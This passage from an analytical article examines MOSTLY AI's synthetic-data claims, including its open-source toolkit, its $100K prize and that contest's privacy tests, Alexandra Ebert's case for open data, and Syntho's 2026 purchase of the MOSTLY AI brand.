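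Boudewijn and colleagues are less enthusiastic about differential privacy. They write that it is often insufficient by itself, that strong settings can make the data much less useful, and that nobody has established which ε is safe enough. They cite a study, co-written by Elliot, in which releasing a sample of the real records gave a better balance of usefulness and risk. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as safe. Ganev and De Cristofaro want protection against any possible attack, while the IEEE group would accept a low measured risk from realistic ones. The GDPR's test of means "reasonably likely to be used" seems closer to the IEEE group's view, but a company taking that view has to keep testing as attacks get easier.

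### The 99.5% claim

Electronic Specifier published its interview with Ebert in the same month as the white paper. The magazine reported that synthetic data preserve "around 99.5% of the information" and are therefore "both privacy-safe and analytically valuable". In the white paper, Ebert and her co-authors wrote that "no generic claims can be made on how private the synthetic data is". They explained that perfectly useful synthetic data would reproduce the original data, while perfectly private data would be random.

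In the 2023 fairness tests by Ebert's colleagues, a model trained on uncorrected synthetic data kept 99% of the AUC it had when trained on real data, or 98% of the portion above what random guessing would score.

Sidorenko and Tiwald ran their main accuracy comparison with only the standard precautions against overfitting (learning the training records too closely). MOSTLY AI's generator came first on two of seven measures. Sidorenko and Tiwald's best privacy results came from versions with extra protection. A customer who wants both accuracy and privacy should ask for figures on each from the same dataset, generated with the same settings.

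### What the IEEE group can settle

The white paper is marked "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD", and its authors speak for themselves rather than their employers. A group like this can agree on terms, compare tests and warn companies about common mistakes, but data protection authorities and courts decide how much risk the GDPR permits.

Boudewijn and colleagues recommend that the IEEE start a formal project to write a standard. They also argue that no single risk threshold could suit every dataset, so the standard would probably have to specify how to test the data but not what score is good enough. Companies could ignore it unless a regulator or contract required them to follow it.

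## Since 2025: a new title, open data and the sale of the brand

Ebert's title changed from Chief Trust Officer to Chief AI and Data Democratization Officer between late October 2024 and late January 2025. Money20/20 still used the old title for her session on 28 October 2024. The earliest known use of the new one is in Startups Magazine's *MOSTLY AI launches industry-grade open source toolkit for synthetic data creation*, an undated article that mentions a remark Elon Musk made "this month", which was January 2025. By 28 January, MOSTLY AI was also advertising the toolkit on its own site, above *The architects of a smarter and fairer future with synthetic data*.

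The company's reason for the change is unconfirmed, and her duties may not have changed much. Riva Media uses the new title but describes her public policy work and her advice to executives and regulators in the same words Money20/20 used in October 2024. For a session on 4 June 2025, Money20/20's European conference printed the new title above a biography that still called her Chief Trust Officer. But the new title fits much of her public work in 2025, when she promoted the toolkit and a $100,000 prize.

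### The free toolkit

In January 2025 MOSTLY AI released its generator as open-source software, so anyone could use it without becoming a customer. A bank can install and train it on its own computers without sending real records to an outside company, though the GDPR still applies to the training.

*MostlyAI Synthetic Data challenge*, a prize entry by Benels, reproduces the software's documentation. Before training, the program sets aside some records to check the result, calculates statistics for each column and converts the values into a form a neural network can use. It can also handle linked tables, such as baseball players and their batting records, and tables containing text, such as news headlines.

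Users can change the mix of records they generate. On 26 June 2025, in ODSC's *Beyond Real*, a podcast for data scientists, Ebert recommended generating extra examples of rare events, because this lets a company use simpler models that people can audit. If a bank has 100 frauds among 100,000 payments, a model that labels every payment legitimate is right 99.9% of the time. Adding several thousand generated frauds forces even a simple model to learn what fraud looks like. But the generated frauds are all based on the same 100 real ones, so they won't help the bank recognise a completely new kind of fraud.

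Another setting, the sampling temperature (T), controls how strongly the software favours common values. In the usual method, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The invented 41-year-old at the Viennese bank had a 70% chance of having a mortgage. With T = 0.5, this becomes:

0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 84%

Customers like her without a mortgage fall from 30% to about 16%. A low temperature gives more typical records, but it also shrinks minorities.

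Ebert told Startups Magazine that the toolkit would let businesses use their data "with zero compromises on privacy". That claim is too strong, and the IEEE white paper she co-wrote later that year rejects such general claims. Publishing the code improves trust because outsiders can inspect it. But it also lets people choose their own privacy settings without the company's help, and some will choose poor ones.

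### The $100,000 prize

From 14 May to 3 July 2025, MOSTLY AI ran a contest to make the best synthetic version of a real dataset. The contest had two categories, each worth $50,000. According to insideHPC's *MOSTLY AI Launches $100K Synthetic Data Prize* (2025), the company called it the largest prize for a hackathon-style contest in synthetic data.

Ebert's documented role in MOSTLY AI's $100K challenge was publicity. In Tech.eu's *MOSTLY AI launches $100K challenge to advance synthetic data innovation* (2025), she compared the contest to the Netflix Prize, a $1 million competition to improve film recommendations. Netflix cancelled a second contest over privacy concerns, and MOSTLY AI's prize announcement presented synthetic data as the solution. The example code for entrants came from an account called "mplatzer", presumably her colleague Michael Platzer's.

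Entrants had to publish all their code, and it had to run in under six hours on a standard machine. They also needed an account created before the contest on the code-sharing site GitHub, which made it harder to enter several times under different names. The judges would assess the top five entries in each category on creativity, ease of use and whether the method would work on other datasets.

Ashish-Soni08 (2025), in *THE MOSTLY AI PRIZE*, recorded the rules and the results of one entrant, who used the company's own models:

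| | Flat data | Sequential data |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 100,000 records, 80 columns | 20,000 groups of 5–10 records, 10 columns |
| Accuracy score | 98.1 | 96 |
| DCR share (limit 52%) | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| Place on the leaderboard | 17th | 11th |

The DCR share is the percentage of synthetic records that are closer to the training data than to the holdout. A generator that has copied nothing should score about 50%. If a fraction c of the synthetic records are exact copies of training records, and the others are equally likely to fall on either side, then:

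DCR share = c + (1 − c) × 50%

When c is 4%, the share is 52%. An entry in the flat category could therefore contain almost 4,000 exact copies of real records and still pass this test.

The contest's second test used the ratio of a synthetic record's distances to its two nearest real records. This ratio is zero for an exact copy, so the test may have detected the copies, depending on how the organisers combined the ratios. Neither test was likely to detect a single revealing value, such as the "Holland-Netherlands" entry in the Adult data.

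In a contest held a few months earlier, teams attacked synthetic data instead. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026) describes how they tried to identify the records used to train a set of generators. The score was the percentage of training records a team identified while wrongly flagging 10% of the other records, so guessing would score about 10%. With a single table, the winning team scored 25% from the synthetic data alone and 46% when it could inspect the generator. The generators were diffusion models, which work differently from MOSTLY AI's generator, so the same attacks might do better or worse against it. But the MOSTLY AI Prize would have been a stronger test of privacy with a round of attacks.

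MOSTLY AI planned to name the winners on 9 July and publish their code, but who won is unconfirmed. Tech.eu reported particular interest from students and people early in their careers, especially in the Global South. This suits the aim of giving more people access to data, although the contest itself used real datasets that were already public but not well known. Ebert said the company had given some columns new names, such as "cat" and "dolphin", to prevent reverse engineering.

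### The case for open data

In her October 2025 interview with Electronic Specifier, Ebert argued that AI can't deliver its benefits to society "if the data lives behind closed doors". According to the prize announcement, the company had in mind records of health, housing, travel and spending. These would tell AI developers more about how people live than the web text and images they mostly use.

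But an organisation can give people access to data without publishing anything. A hospital can let approved researchers analyse real records on its own computers and take away only the results. They would have exact figures, including the rare cases that a synthetic data generator leaves out. However, approval takes time and few people get it, whereas Ebert wants startups and students to have access too. The two methods can also work together. SYNTHIA describes synthetic data as a "complementary tool", and a researcher could explore a synthetic table first, then ask the hospital to check an important finding against the real records.

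Ebert acknowledged that large organisations have little incentive to open their data, and that few governments have frameworks to support it. More accurate synthetic data could make companies even less willing to share. If a supermarket publishes synthetic sales records that show researchers how its customers shop, its competitors can learn the same thing. Ebert wants policy to change, but she doesn't mention in the interview a specific law or payment that would give the supermarket a reason to share.

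### Privacy as a shield

Ebert also said that data owners often use privacy "as a shield" when governments ask for their data. This is plausible, because privacy is a more respectable reason for refusing than fear of competition. But she gave no examples, and outsiders cannot easily tell such a refusal from a sincere one. In January 2025 she had herself told Startups Magazine that companies were locking up customer data "for fear of breaking data privacy regulations".

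Some of that fear is reasonable, since the legal status of synthetic data isn't fully settled. A hospital that publishes a dataset that exposes patient information may face a fine and angry patients, while most of the benefits of publishing go to other people. A government could find out whether privacy is the real obstacle by offering to pay for independent testing and accept the legal risk. A data owner who still refused to publish would probably have another reason.

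### Minorities and invented people

Ebert also complained that older anonymisation methods remove minorities from data, although her own method removes the rarest cases too. On the ODSC podcast she went further, asking, "what if our data was as inclusive as we needed it to be?" A generator can add records for a small group, but it can't supply facts that nobody collected.

For example, a city surveys 40 wheelchair users and finds that 30% of them can't reach their nearest tram stop. The usual 95% margin of error is:

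1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40) ≈ 14 percentage points

The city then generates 4,000 synthetic wheelchair users from the survey. An analyst who treats them as real people will calculate a margin of error of only 1.4 points, although the city still has answers from just 40 people. If those 40 all live near the centre, the synthetic users will have the same bias. The extra records may help give wheelchair users more weight in a model, but the city needs to interview more of them to find out how many are stranded.

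### The cost of not sharing

Ebert thinks policymakers should ask, "what is the cost of not sharing data?" It's a good question because the harm from not sharing is easy to miss. If a hospital leaks its records, the patients can complain, but nobody knows which patients would have lived if researchers had seen the data sooner.

Publishing data is risky because it is permanent. A hospital that keeps its data locked this year can release them next year, but it can't recall a table that thousands of people have downloaded, even if someone later invents a better attack. Ebert could reply that waiting also does permanent harm, since a treatment that arrives next year is too late for some patients. Both points are right, so whether to publish depends on the dataset. Publishing synthetic tram journeys could do much less harm than publishing synthetic records from an HIV clinic. Policymakers should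 also compare publication with supervised access, which may provide most of the benefit with less risk.

Ebert told Electronic Specifier that "the future is, very clearly, open synthetic data", and compared the access to information it would bring with that brought by the printing press and the Internet. She was more measured about responsible AI than in 2022, and said engineers and data scientists couldn't be left to manage it alone. She also wanted lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and people from different cultures involved.

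### The sale to Syntho

On 9 June 2026 Syntho, an Amsterdam synthetic data company that had competed directly with MOSTLY AI, announced that it had acquired "the MOSTLY AI trademark and related assets". According to Numeum's directory, the brand would continue as "MOSTLY AI, powered by Syntho". Wim Kees Janssen is Syntho's chief executive and co-founder.

Syntho did not give a price or specify the related assets, which could range from software and customer contracts to little more than a website. Buying a company's trademark and assets is different from buying the company itself, which may continue under another name, close down or go into insolvency. It is unconfirmed which of these happened to MOSTLY AI.

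What happened to the staff is also unconfirmed. MOSTLY AI said on its site in January 2025 that it had more than 35 employees, and Syntho's announcement doesn't mention any of them. People who already have the open-source toolkit can normally keep using it under its licence, whoever owns the brand, but updates may be harder to get. Updates matter for privacy software because methods of attack improve.

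Syntho promotes its platform mainly for managing test data, the artificial records companies use to try out software. This purpose is narrower than that of Ebert's campaign for open data. The directory entry still has the slogan "Data for Everyone" under the MOSTLY AI name.

The latest dated source for Ebert's job title is from October 2025, when Electronic Specifier called her Chief AI and Data Democratization Officer of MOSTLY AI. The IEEE white paper also named her as chair of the IEEE synthetic data group that month. Riva Media still advertises her under the MOSTLY AI title, but its page is undated and may predate the sale. It is unconfirmed whether she joined Syntho, left before the sale or now works independently.
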